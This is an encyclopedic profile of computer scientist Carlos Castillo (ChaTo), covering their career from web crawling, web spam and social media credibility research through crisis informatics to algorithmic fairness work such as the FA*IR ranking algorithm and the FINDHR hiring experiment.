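# Carlos Castillo (ChaTo): a career from web mining to algorithmic fairness

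## Career, appointments and honours

Carlos Castillo, who goes by ChaTo and uses they/them pronouns, is a Chilean-trained computer scientist and an ICREA research professor at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona. They are known for earlier research on the quality of web content, the credibility of what people post online, and what emergency services can learn from the web during a disaster. They are also known for more recent work on whether algorithms that rank or score people, such as job applicants and prisoners, treat them fairly.

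Castillo's background is in information retrieval, the study of how to find and order items, such as web pages, that answer a query. They also call themselves a web miner, someone who extracts patterns from the content, links and usage records of the web. Castillo's main field today is algorithmic fairness, the study of how to detect, measure and reduce unjust differences in how algorithms treat people. Much of that field relies on the concept of a protected group, a set of people whom law or policy protects from discrimination based on a shared trait, such as gender or ethnicity.

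### Chile, Rome and Yahoo

Castillo took a six-year degree in computer engineering at the University of Chile and stayed on for a doctorate, completed in 2004. The thesis was about web crawlers, programs that download web pages by following links. The supervisor was Ricardo Baeza-Yates, according to Castillo's CV of December 2024, the fullest account of the career. Baeza-Yates, an information retrieval researcher, became a frequent co-author and founded the Barcelona group that Castillo now leads.

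Castillo then held two short postdoctoral positions. At Pompeu Fabra in 2005, they led some of the first large-scale studies of national web domains, meaning all the pages in one country's part of the web. At Sapienza University of Rome in 2006, they worked on web spam, which is pages built to trick search engines into ranking them highly. Castillo treated the web as a graph, with pages as points and links as lines, and looked for patterns in the links that indicated spam.

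Yahoo! Research in Barcelona hired Castillo in 2006, first as a postdoc funded partly by a public Torres Quevedo grant and later as a scientist paid entirely by Yahoo. His job was to mine links, page contents and queries. Queries were the new source of data, available because a search company records what people type and what they type next. Much of his work with Paolo Boldi, Francesco Bonchi and others used the query-flow graph, in which an arrow from one query to another means that users tend to move from the first to the second. Castillo also led development of two internal products, a semantic search demo called Correlator and a query analysis platform called Clues, and co-supervised nine doctoral students during internships. By the time he left Yahoo in 2012, he and his colleagues were studying social media as much as web pages, including the credibility of news on Twitter.

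### Qatar and crisis computing

Castillo joined the Qatar Computing Research Institute in 2012 as a senior scientist in its social computing department and later became principal scientist. There they created the crisis computing team, their entry into crisis informatics, which studies how people produce and use information in disasters, especially on social media. The Qatar Foundation funded the whole team. Castillo recruited and managed seven people: two scientists, a postdoc, an engineer and three research assistants. Six doctoral students also came as interns.

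AIDR, the team's software for sorting disaster messages, won the Grand Prize at the World Open Source Software Challenge. The audience for the research also changed, and Castillo gave invited talks at venues including a crisis mapping conference in Nairobi and a humanitarian policy forum at the United Nations. The book *Big Crisis Data* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), which collects the methods, came out after the team had left.

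Until 2015 Castillo had worked only in laboratories that did not depend on outside competitive grants. That ended with the return to Barcelona.

### Eurecat and the turn to fairness

In 2016 Castillo became director of research for data science at Eurecat, a Catalan technology centre. He ran a group of four scientists and two doctoral students that took part in four EU-funded projects. He also took up new research topics, including fairness in information retrieval and data mining, and ways of anonymising data so that others can analyse it without exposing anyone.

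The clearest marker of the turn is a tutorial that Castillo gave with Sara Hajian, also of Eurecat, and Francesco Bonchi, by then at the ISI Foundation in Turin, at the data mining conference KDD in San Francisco in August 2016. In the paper that goes with it, Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo, in *Algorithmic Bias*, explain why an algorithm can discriminate when its developer has no such intention. One reason is the data. If past decisions were discriminatory, software that learns from them can repeat the pattern or even amplify it. The other reason is less obvious. Deleting the sensitive trait from the data doesn't settle the matter, because other columns correlate with it. (Take a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic group: a model that never sees ethnicity can still pick it up from the postcode.)

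The tutorial divided the remedies in two. Discrimination discovery means searching historical records of decisions for unfair treatment that has already happened. Discrimination prevention means making sure that a model doesn't produce discriminatory decisions even when its data lean against a protected group, and there are three places to intervene:

- before training, by correcting the data;
- during training, by building a constraint against discrimination into the algorithm;
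- after training, by modifying the model's results.

Castillo seems to have come into fairness research through the tutorial's other two instructors, Hajian and Bonchi, and to have started by surveying the field. Hajian had published on preventing discrimination in data mining since at least 2013, and Bonchi was an old colleague from Yahoo. Hajian is an author of five of the sixteen works in the tutorial's reference list, and Castillo of none. Castillo's instructor entry mentions books on crisis data, influence in social networks and adversarial web search, but nothing on discrimination. Castillo's first research paper on fairness, about the ranking algorithm FA*IR, came out in 2017 with Hajian and Bonchi as co-authors.

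Doubts about data were probably a second route to Castillo's work on algorithmic fairness. Also in 2016, Castillo began giving a tutorial on the limits of social data with two colleagues and Alexandra Olteanu, a former Qatar intern whose doctorate Castillo had co-advised. Castillo had spent years asking whom a stream of tweets leaves out, which is close to asking whom a hiring algorithm leaves out.

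### Pompeu Fabra and the ICREA chair

Castillo moved to Pompeu Fabra in 2017 as distinguished research professor, to lead the Web Science and Social Computing group. The Catalan agency for university quality had accredited them as a full professor the year before. Castillo's research increasingly dealt with fairness, and the move brought opportunities that an industrial laboratory could not easily have offered, such as a formal agreement with the Catalan Department of Justice, from 2020, to share data on reoffending. Castillo also set up a course on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in data processing, which they teach with colleagues from law and philosophy.

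The ICREA chair came in 2021. ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, is a foundation with the support of the Catalan government, and it works as an employer without a campus. It hires researchers and places them in universities and research centres, at present more than 300 people in 48 host institutions, according to ICREA's *Who we are*. The contract is permanent, equivalent to tenure, and free of teaching and administrative obligations. (Castillo's CV lists two UPF courses as ongoing all the same.)

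According to its guide for evaluators (ICREA, 2026), ICREA selects researchers by peer review, solely on scientific excellence and leadership and without quotas of any kind. Panel members first grade the applications alone, without knowing who else is on the panel. The grades are used only to draw up a shortlist, usually about a third of the original list, and any member can put an application back on it without giving a reason. The panel then meets and agrees on a ranking by consensus, without a vote. ICREA also discourages the use of algorithms to rank candidates, the kind of algorithm Castillo designs. The guide was published about five years after Castillo's appointment in 2021, so parts of the procedure may have differed then.

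According to ICREA's 2025 call for applications, external committees still review tenured professors after three years and every five years after that, and a positive review brings a pay rise.

### The research group and its new name

The group at UPF is now called Social and Responsible Computing. It most likely changed its name between the middle of 2023 and 2025. UPF's page on the group's research areas has a photograph captioned "The WSSC group as of July 2023", using the initials of the old name. Castillo's CV still had the old name in December 2024. The new name now heads UPF's list of members, which includes three doctoral graduates of 2025. ICREA's latest yearbook entry, *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, still uses the old name next to publications from 2025, while ICREA's profile, *Castillo Ocaranza, Carlos*, gives the new name as "Responsible and Social Computing".

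The group's emphasis changed with the new label. Castillo's CV of May 2023 listed its focus as algorithmic fairness, crisis informatics and web data mining. By December 2024, "responsible AI" had replaced crisis informatics. Today UPF's *Social and Responsible Computing Research Group* describes its aim as the responsible use of artificial intelligence, especially in high-risk applications: access to jobs, education, justice, health and emergency services. The group also studies the social web and still lists crisis informatics among its research areas.

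Castillo still leads the group and advises or co-advises five of its thirteen current doctoral students. Castillo's home page gives a shorter list of research topics than the group's: discrimination in algorithmic hiring, the prediction of reoffending, and gender bias in students' evaluations of teaching. Castillo coordinated FINDHR, a European project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring with a grant for 2022 to 2025. In January 2026, after the grant period, a UPF news headline cited Castillo's warning of "invisible discrimination" on job search platforms.

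### Conferences and journals

In computer science, conferences matter about as much as journals, and their chairs help decide which topics a field accepts. Castillo's organising work has closely followed their research. They chaired workshops on adversarial information retrieval in 2007 and 2008, co-founded one on web quality that ran from 2011 to 2014, and then chaired three on social media in disasters. As programme co-chair, they helped lead the selection of papers for WSDM (Web Search and Data Mining) in 2014 and The Web Conference in 2023.

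Castillo's appointment with the widest effect was probably as general co-chair of FAT* 2020, alongside the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. FAT*, since renamed FAccT, is the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. After editions in New York and Atlanta, the third was the first in Europe, held in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020. In the programme of ACM FAT* (2020), the two chairs explain that they appointed separate selection committees for computer science, for law, and for the social sciences and humanities. As a result, lawyers rather than computer scientists judged the legal papers.

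The accepted papers fit that plan. Three have the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in their titles, and others deal with German rules for social networks and with automated hiring in the United Kingdom. It is hard to say how much of this the committees brought about, since a conference in Barcelona would have attracted European lawyers anyway.

Castillo then sat on the conference's executive committee from 2020 to 2023. They joined the editorial board of *ACM Transactions on the Web* in 2015, and their own biography still lists the role as current. They also served on the editorial board of *ACM Transactions on Social Computing* from 2018 to 2022.

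### Honours

The CV lists five best paper awards and two test-of-time awards, which conferences give to papers that have proved influential after ten years. It also lists two professional distinctions, one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, and the other a fellowship of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. ELLIS's *ChaTo Castillo* confirms that the fellowship is current.

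| Year | Honour | Paper and lead author |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Best paper, Web Intelligence | How users reformulate queries (Paolo Boldi) |
| 2013 | Best paper, ISCRAM (crisis management) | Extracting information from disaster messages (Muhammad Imran) |
| 2018 | Test of time, for a WSDM paper of 2008 | Finding high-quality content in social media (Eugene Agichtein) |
| 2019 | Best paper, ICAIL (AI and law) | Machine learning and unfairness in juvenile justice (Marius Miron) |
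| 2019 | Best paper, ISCRAM | Social media in a European flood warning system (Valerio Lorini) |
| 2019 | ELLIS Fellow | – |
| 2020 | ACM Distinguished Member | – |
| 2021 | Test of time, for a WWW paper of 2011 | Information credibility on Twitter (Carlos Castillo) |
| 2022 | Best paper, The Web Conference | Reducing radicalisation pathways in recommendations (Francesco Fabbri) |

Castillo is first author of only one of the seven papers. Lorini and Fabbri were Castillo's doctoral students, and Imran was an intern and then a postdoc in Qatar. The awards therefore reflect Castillo's work as a supervisor and collaborator as much as Castillo's individual work. They also show that recognition for fairness research is recent, since both test-of-time awards went to work from well before 2016 on the quality of social media content.

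These awards are better evidence of standing than the descriptions on institutional websites. For example, ELLIS Alicante, where Castillo is a member of the scientific advisory board, describes Castillo as influential and highly cited in wording that matches the biography Castillo offers on their own site for anyone to copy. Citation counts do support "highly cited", though they vary by database. In mid-2023 Google Scholar had 25,129 citations of Castillo's work, Scopus 11,946 and the ACM Digital Library 7,790.

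## Large-scale studies of the web and social media

From about 2002 to 2019, most of Castillo's research was observational, based on what people had already put online or clicked on. Researchers can study millions of cases this way at low cost, but they have little control over who is in the data, which shows what people did but not why.

Castillo's large-scale studies of the web began with his doctoral thesis, *Effective Web Crawling* (2004). It was part of WIRE, a project to develop open-source software for collecting and searching the web. The thesis addresses, among other questions, which page a crawler should download next and when it should stop.

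### Which page to download next

No crawler can fetch the whole web. Bandwidth costs money, pages change during the crawl, and some sites generate new pages endlessly. Politeness rules also limit a crawler to one connection to a site at a time, with a wait between requests (15 seconds by default in Castillo's crawls). A crawler can only reach a page through a link on a page it has already downloaded, so it works with incomplete information about the web.

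Baeza-Yates, Castillo and colleagues (2005), in *Crawling a Country*, compared ways of choosing the next page. The web changes so fast that two live crawls never face the same conditions, so the team used a simulator. They downloaded the national domains of Chile and Greece twice each in 2004, between 2.4 and 3.6 million pages per crawl, and replayed each strategy on the saved graphs. They scored a page's importance by its Pagerank, which is high when many pages with a high Pagerank link to it:

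$$PR(p) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{x \to p}\frac{PR(x)}{L(x)}$$

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over the pages x that link to p, and L(x) is the number of links on x. Pagerank models a surfer who usually follows a random link but, with probability ε (0.15 in these experiments), jumps to a random page. A page's Pagerank is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

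The third column of the table shows the share of total Pagerank a strategy had collected, averaged over the whole crawl. A random order would score about 0.5. Kendall's tau compares the download order with the order by true Pagerank, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Strategy | What the crawler downloads next | Average Pagerank collected | Kendall's tau |
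|---|---|---|---|
| Backlink-count | The page with the most known links to it | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Batch-pagerank | The page with the highest Pagerank estimated so far | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Breadth-first | Pages in the order in which it found them | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| OPIC | The page that has received the most "cash", which each page splits among its links | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Larger-sites-first | A page from the site with the most pages waiting | 0.67 | 0.25 |
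| Historical | The page with the highest Pagerank in an earlier crawl (best variant) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Omniscient | The page with the highest true Pagerank, which no real crawler knows | 0.74 | 0.65 |

OPIC and larger-sites-first beat the baseline, breadth-first search, by only 0.03, less than the 0.04 spread in breadth-first's own scores across the four crawls. Breadth-first did about as well as they did for the first 20 to 30% of pages, then fell behind. The historical strategies did better still, but the team could test them on only one pair of crawls.

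The stronger case for larger-sites-first is practical. A crawler that leaves big sites until last ends up with only a few sites in its queue, so the politeness rule keeps it idle much of the time. The strategy also takes little computation because it only counts waiting pages. The team tested it and breadth-first on the live Greek web in consecutive weeks, and larger-sites-first collected both pages and Pagerank faster.

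The experiments rely on Pagerank as a stand-in for quality because Baeza-Yates and colleagues couldn't get human judgements on millions of pages. They concede that spammers manipulate Pagerank and that it favours older pages. The experiments therefore show how to find well-linked pages early, but these may not be the pages people find most useful.

### When to stop

Some websites can generate pages endlessly, such as an online calendar whose "next month" link produces empty months for as long as a crawler follows it. Baeza-Yates and Castillo proposed that crawlers go only about as deep into a site as human visitors do, first in a 2004 workshop paper subtitled "Five Levels are Enough" and then in a longer journal version.

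In that version, *Crawling the Infinite Web*, the simplest useful model has a visitor who goes one level deeper with probability q at each step, and otherwise leaves. Each level then gets q times the visits of the level before it, so the share of page views in levels 0 to k is:

$$1 - q^{k+1}$$

With q at 0.5, the entry page and the next three levels account for about 94% of views.

The two researchers checked the model against access logs from 13 websites in Chile, Spain, Italy and the United States. It fitted most of them with an error below 5%. At most sites, more than 90% of visits were within three or four clicks of the entry page. For the two blogs in the sample, 90% of visits were within six or seven clicks, but two blogs are too few to generalize from. The logs also miss some returns to earlier pages, because browsers keep copies. Baeza-Yates and Castillo expected this to make visits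 look deeper than they were, so correcting for it would strengthen their conclusion.

The finding doesn't fully justify the rule, because the logs measure depth from the page where a visitor entered the site, while a crawler usually starts at the home page. At one site, only 1% of sessions began at the home page. The rule therefore also assumes that people mostly enter a site near the top. The logs broadly support this assumption, with exceptions such as mailing list archives, which people tend to reach through a search engine.

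### Links as evidence of spam

A crawler that collects well-linked pages also collects pages whose owners have faked the links. In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2007) used the pattern of links to detect such pages. They first trained an ordinary classifier on labelled examples to predict whether a host (roughly, a website) was spam, based on its content and links. They then found that linked hosts tend to be either both spam or both honest.

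The team used this regularity to correct the first predictions in three ways. The first was to divide the graph into clusters of closely linked hosts and give every host its cluster's majority label. The second was to spread each predicted label along the links to neighbouring hosts. The third was to add the neighbours' predicted labels to each host's data and retrain the classifier.

The team tested the system on a large public dataset and reported that it was accurate. However, the majority vote mislabels an honest site when most of its neighbours are dishonest. That error may be acceptable in a search engine, but judging a job applicant by their neighbours would be much harder to defend. Castillo's later work on ranking people deals with problems of that kind.

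### From quality to credibility

Once anyone could post, search engines also had to separate good contributions from poor ones. *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media* (2008), with Eugene Agichtein as lead author, used Yahoo! Answers, a site where users answered each other's questions, as its test case. Human editors labelled questions and answers for quality. The researchers then trained a classifier on three kinds of evidence: the text, relations between users (such as who answers whom), and usage figures such as clicks. The classifier separated high-quality items from the rest with an accuracy close to that of humans.

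Much of the data a classifier can use comes from the community's own activity, such as readers voting for an answer or returning to a reliable contributor, even if nobody designed that data for classification.

In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) applied the same approach to news. They identified topics from bursts of activity. One group of human judges separated newsworthy topics from casual conversation, and a second group rated how credible each newsworthy topic was. The features included how users posted and reposted, the text of the posts, and whether the posts cited outside sources.

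The classifier sorted topics into credible and not credible with precision and recall of 70 to 80%. For the credible class, precision is the share of topics the classifier marked credible that the judges had also rated credible. Recall is the share of topics the judges rated credible that the classifier also marked credible.

Both figures measure agreement with the judges, whose labels record what they found believable, which can differ from what was true. If a false rumour convinces the judges, a classifier that calls it credible is scored as correct. Poblete told the Universidad de Chile that the motive had been to give people indicators of what is true and what isn't. The study partly achieves this, since a topic that readers find doubtful is probably worth checking, but it can't show what that check would find.

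A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Predicting Information Credibility in Time-Sensitive Social Media* (2013), tested whether a model trained on English topics would transfer to Spanish topics from a natural disaster. By then, Castillo had taken up similar work in Qatar.

### Sorting messages in a disaster

In 2014, Muhammad Imran, Castillo and colleagues presented AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), which combined volunteers with machine learning to sort Twitter messages about disasters. Thousands of people may post within minutes of an earthquake, but only some of their posts help rescue teams. AIDR's users chose which messages to collect and set the categories, such as "needs" or "damage". Volunteers labelled a sample of the incoming messages, and a classifier learned from these labels to sort the rest. The volunteers kept labelling as the event developed.

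People are involved during the event because disasters differ. A classifier trained on a flood in one country may miss what matters after an earthquake in another, where people write in a different language and need different things.

The team tested whether AIDR could tell informative tweets from uninformative ones, using tweets from the 2013 earthquake in Pakistan. It scored 80% on a measure called AUC, meaning that, given one tweet of each kind, the classifier would rate the informative one higher about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding what to read first, but the score doesn't measure whether a tweet is correct or whether anyone acted on it.

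*Big Crisis Data* (2016) combines the two sides of this work. According to Castillo's CV, the first part of the book covers technical topics, including databases, language processing and network analysis. The second part covers the context in which people process the data, including crowdsourcing and visualisation.

### What emergency managers do now

Emergency professionals, whom AIDR was meant to help, have since changed how they use social media. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025, with Castillo as last author) reports on 153 survey responses collected in 2022 from emergency professionals in the United States and Europe, and on interviews with 11 of the respondents. Over 75% of respondents said their agencies used social media daily or weekly. One interviewee said they no longer knew what "non-traditional" media meant, since social media had become mainstream.

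Agencies now use social media for conversation as well as announcements. During wildfires in Turkey, one European response centre received 20,000 comments, many asking it to send help. Other agencies post advice between emergencies so that they already have an audience when one happens. One volunteer group gained more followers than its country's civil protection agency.

Continuous monitoring accounted for less than 20% of the uses that respondents named. The barrier they chose most often was a lack of staff or management support (36%), followed by unverified information (29%). Better classifiers would help more with unverified information than with the lack of support. Location is also still a problem, and one agency that asks people who reply to its posts where they are finds that many don't want to tell the government.

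The newest difficulty is that the public is now spread across different platforms. A county emergency manager said that "people's viewpoint determines which platform they use", so even opening an account on one network can look like taking sides. Tools that read only Twitter, as AIDR did, would now miss much of the public.

Purohit and colleagues also conclude that social media use has spread from disaster response to disaster preparation. The interviews support this better than the survey does, because the survey question behind it asked about respondents' job duties, not when they used social media. The sample is also limited, since respondents volunteered, 36% of them worked in Portugal, and people with no interest in social media probably had less reason to answer.

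### Who and what the data leave out

*Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review led by Alexandra Olteanu, covers problems of this sort. It defines data bias as a systematic distortion that makes a sample unrepresentative, and it distinguishes research about a platform from research that uses a platform to learn about the outside world. The distinction matters for Castillo's own work, because a map of earthquake damage drawn from tweets has to be right about the earthquake, while a study of which answers on Yahoo! Answers are good only has to be right about that site.

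They also ask about construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what the researcher thinks it does. The Twitter credibility score would lack construct validity if it were treated as a measure of truth.

Population bias is a difference between the people in the data and the people the researcher wants to study. Olteanu and colleagues cite research showing that men and city dwellers were over-represented on Twitter, and women on Pinterest. In a disaster, a badly hit village with few Twitter users could therefore look safer than a lightly damaged city.

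Behavioural bias concerns what people do on a platform, and it can distort results even if the sample is representative. On the app Foursquare, for example, users "check in" at the places they visit, but a study cited in the review found that about 75% of check-ins didn't match users' real movements. The app rewarded check-ins in a competitive game, so a researcher who took them as a record of travel would partly be measuring how people played, however many check-ins they collected.

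The review offers no general correction for these biases. A later editorial, *Critical data and algorithm studies* (2023), lists the review's recommendations, which include documenting datasets in detail, making platforms easier to audit, and repeating studies on other platforms and groups of people. Since 2019, Twitter, now X, has restricted free access to its data, so outside researchers can no longer easily repeat studies like the one Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete carried out in 2011.

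## Fair ranking, from an algorithm to tests with recruiters

Castillo's observational studies could show whom a system left out, but not what would happen if someone changed it. Castillo's work on ranking people, which does make such changes, began in 2017 with an algorithm that reorders a list of candidates. By 2025 it included experiments on how people choose from reordered lists.

Meike Zehlike of the Technical University of Berlin led the work on the algorithm, FA\*IR. The paper *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from XING, a job site that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search there for economists returned 27% women among the top 40 profiles but only one woman in the top ten. A recruiter who stopped after ten profiles would have seen a much smaller share of women than one who read all 40. FA\*IR therefore requires a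 minimum share of protected candidates in every top portion of the list (the top two, the top three and so on). Zehlike and colleagues call this condition ranked group fairness.

### How FA\*IR builds a list

The user gives FA\*IR a score for each candidate, a record of who belongs to the protected group, and the number of places to fill. The user also sets a minimum share of protected candidates, p, and a significance level, α, which is the risk they accept of rejecting a fair ranking.

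FA\*IR compares the list with what chance would produce if each place went to a protected candidate with probability p. If the top i places hold t protected candidates, the probability of getting t or fewer by chance is a binomial sum:

$$F(t; i, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \binom{i}{j} p^j (1-p)^{i-j}$$

A portion fails if this probability is α or less, and the whole list passes only if every top portion does.

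Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Chance leaves protected candidates out of the top three 12.5% of the time, which passes, and out of the top four 6.25% of the time, which fails. The list therefore needs a protected candidate by fourth place. The same calculation gives a minimum for every portion:

| Places from the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
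| Protected candidates needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

FA\*IR computes this table in advance. It then puts the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, each sorted by score, and fills the list from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the next place, FA\*IR takes the one at the front of the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring candidate from the front of the two queues.

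Suppose there are five places, the non-protected candidates score 95, 90, 88, 85 and 80, and the protected candidates score 84 and 70. Ranked by score alone, the top five are 95, 90, 88, 85 and 84. FA\*IR keeps the first three in place. According to the table, the fourth place must go to a protected candidate, so the candidate with 84 moves up to fourth and the one with 85 drops to fifth. The same five people are still selected. If there were only four places, the candidate with 85 would be left out.

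The method is greedy, meaning that it never revises a choice. Greedy methods often miss the best overall solution, but Zehlike and colleagues prove that this one doesn't. Among all lists that pass the test and keep each group in order of score, FA\*IR minimises the largest loss to any one person, first for people left off the list and then for people on it. The guarantee requires enough protected candidates to fill the list.

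### Why many tests need a stricter α

A list of twelve places has twelve portions to test, and a fair list can fail each test by chance. With the table above, a list built by tossing a fair coin fails at least one test about 15% of the time, not 10%. This risk grows with the length of the list, so each test needs a stricter α.

The usual correction for independent tests would be too strict because the portions overlap. A list with too few protected candidates in its top nine probably also has too few in its top ten. Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the failure probability for the whole list and search for the α that brings it back to 10%. For p = 0.5, this α is about 0.02 for a list of 100 places and just under 0.01 for 1,000.

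This search didn't work for very short lists with a low p. The minimum counts are whole numbers, so the failure probability jumps as α changes, and there may be no α that gives exactly 10%. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) corrected the search. (Despite its title, the note deals with one protected group and one non-protected group.) Only a limited number of tables exist for a given p and length, so the new version picks the one whose failure probability is closest to the target. The correction changes neither the fairness condition nor the five-place example, where a coin-toss list already fails only 6.25% of the time.

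### Results on real data

Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a US questionnaire used to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and the people least likely to reoffend were ranked highest. The others were German credit ratings, scores from the SAT (a US college admission test), and the XING profiles. The table shows five of the ten tests.

| List and protected group | p | Protected share, by score alone | Protected share, FA\*IR | Quality of list | Places lost by the worst-treated person |
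|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, top 1,000, African Americans | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| German credit, top 100, under 25 | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| German credit, top 100, under 35 | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| SAT, top 1,500, women | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |
| XING economists, all 40, women | 0.3 | 28% | 28% | 1.000 | 0 |

The quality measure, NDCG, adds up the candidates' scores with more weight on the top places, and a list ranked by score alone gets 1. The final shares can be lower than p because the test allows gaps that could be due to chance.

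Quality hardly changes, partly because the measure depends mostly on the first few places. The last column shows that one person on the COMPAS list dropped 319 places, which can't be seen in the average. Whether that drop is unjust depends on how accurate the scores are. If COMPAS overstates the risk for African Americans, the person was probably ranked too high before.

The team compared its method with an earlier one that gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same rank in the other group. On the COMPAS list, the earlier method moved its worst-treated person down 393 places, although it also raised the African American share further, to 51%. The earlier method did less harm only on the SAT list, where its worst-treated person lost 241 places, compared with 365 under the team's method.

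The XING result is weak evidence about XING itself because the team couldn't see the site's own scores. They calculated a substitute by multiplying months of work and education by profile views. The ranking by that score already passed the test.

### What FA\*IR leaves to its user

FA\*IR doesn't determine whether a gap between groups is unjust. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know already that the original ranking is based on unreasonable grounds, and to take the value of p from a law or a voluntary commitment. They mention Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts, and a US goal for people with disabilities to make up 12% of workers in federal agencies.

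These choices largely determine the result. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the table requires no protected candidates in the first twelve places, so an employer could run FA\*IR on a short list, change nothing and call the result fair. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) write in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field, that fairness "is never purely technical", and the choice of p is a good example.

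### Several groups, small pools and equal exposure

Running FA\*IR once for each protected group doesn't work. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, including Castillo, 2022) gives the example of a credit ranking that protects young white and older black applicants, each with p = 0.3. Both runs require a candidate from their own group in seventh place, which only one person can fill. Merging the groups and setting p = 0.6 doesn't work either, because if the scores are more biased against the young, older black applicants can fill the quota first. The 2022 version replaces the coin with a die that has one side per group. Many different mixes of groups can now pass, so the method replaces the table with a branching tree of options, which takes more computation. It can also treat a combination, such as young black applicants, as a separate group.

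FA\*IR is also less accurate for small pools, because it treats each position as an independent coin toss even though picking a person removes them from the pool. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) models draws from the actual pool instead, which matters once the list takes more than about a tenth of the candidates. With ten applicants, five of them protected, a random draw leaves protected people out of the top three 8% of the time, not the 12.5% that coin tosses would give. At α = 0.1, the list therefore needs a protected candidate by third place instead of fourth. Many real shortlists come from pools of about this size.

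FA\*IR repairs a ranking after another system has made it. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, instead train the ranking system itself to be fair. Their method, DELTR, starts from position bias, the tendency to choose items because they stand near the top of a list. A candidate's exposure is the attention they can expect given their likely positions:

$$\text{Exposure}(d) = \sum_{j} P_{d,j} \cdot v_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{\log(1+j)}$$

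Here P is the probability that candidate d lands in position j, and v is the weight of that position. Tenth place has about 29% of the weight of first place. In practice, DELTR simplifies this by using only the probability of coming first. During training, it penalises ranking errors and any shortfall in the protected group's average exposure, but not any excess.

On three real datasets, DELTR did better on relevance and equal exposure than applying FA\*IR before or after training. Where the training data was discriminatory, equalising exposure even made the results more relevant. Zehlike and colleagues also draw a legal argument from a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had thrown out test results because white firefighters did better. The court allowed employers to consider racial impact while designing a test, which is closer to what DELTR does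 than to FA\*IR's reordering. The argument is about US law, but Castillo's next project was European.

### FINDHR and the shortlisting experiment

All of these methods adjust who gets seen, in the hope that this changes who gets hired. Castillo had a chance to test that as coordinator of FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), an EU project on hiring algorithms. It had 13 partner organisations and began in November 2022. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *FINDHR* gives its end date as 31 October 2025, while AlgorithmWatch's *Project "FINDHR"* (2022) gives January 2026. The later date probably allows for publishing the results, since the University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026) announced the project's tools and recommendations that month. AlgorithmWatch offers the findings as three toolkits for different audiences, with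 advice on preventing discrimination in recruitment.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues, with Castillo as last author, reported the test in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, which appeared online in December 2025. They wrote 200 synthetic profiles, 20 for each of ten jobs, and used names to mark the candidates as European or non-European. Half of the non-Europeans were long-term residents whose profiles otherwise resembled those of Europeans. The rest were recent migrants, who had foreign employers and schools and described the same skills in less common terms. The team designed both groups to be equally qualified, and crowd workers rated each profile's fitness for the job without seeing names or organisations.

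Another 142 crowd workers then acted as recruiters. Each saw pools of either 10 or 20 candidates and had to shortlist either one or three. Some saw full profiles and others had to click for details, and half read that an AI had selected the list. The order of candidates varied from job to job:

- by fitness rating alone;
- a discriminatory order, which picked the next European with probability 0.8 at each place;
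- a positive-action order, which picked the next non-European with probability 0.8.

The study has one measure for exposure and one for outcomes. Relative exposure difference (RED) compares how visible the two groups are, and relative demographic disparity (RDD) compares how often people shortlist them:

$$\text{RED} = \frac{\text{Exp}_{EU} - \text{Exp}_{NEU}}{\text{Exp}_{EU} + \text{Exp}_{NEU}}, \qquad \text{RDD} = \frac{P_{EU} - P_{NEU}}{\max(P_{EU}, P_{NEU})}$$

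Exp is a group's exposure and P is its members' chance of making the shortlist. On both measures, zero means the groups are balanced and a positive figure means Europeans have the advantage. An RDD of 0.12 means non-Europeans' chances were 12% lower. A third measure, the difference between the groups' shares of the shortlist, showed the same pattern.

| Order of candidates | RDD, all tasks | RDD, strong position bias |
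|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By fitness | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Positive action | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Ranking by fitness gave the two groups nearly equal exposure, but Europeans still had better outcomes. The other two orders each put one group on top, with the same advantage in exposure. Putting Europeans on top gave them much better outcomes than non-Europeans, while putting non-Europeans on top only made the two groups' outcomes equal.

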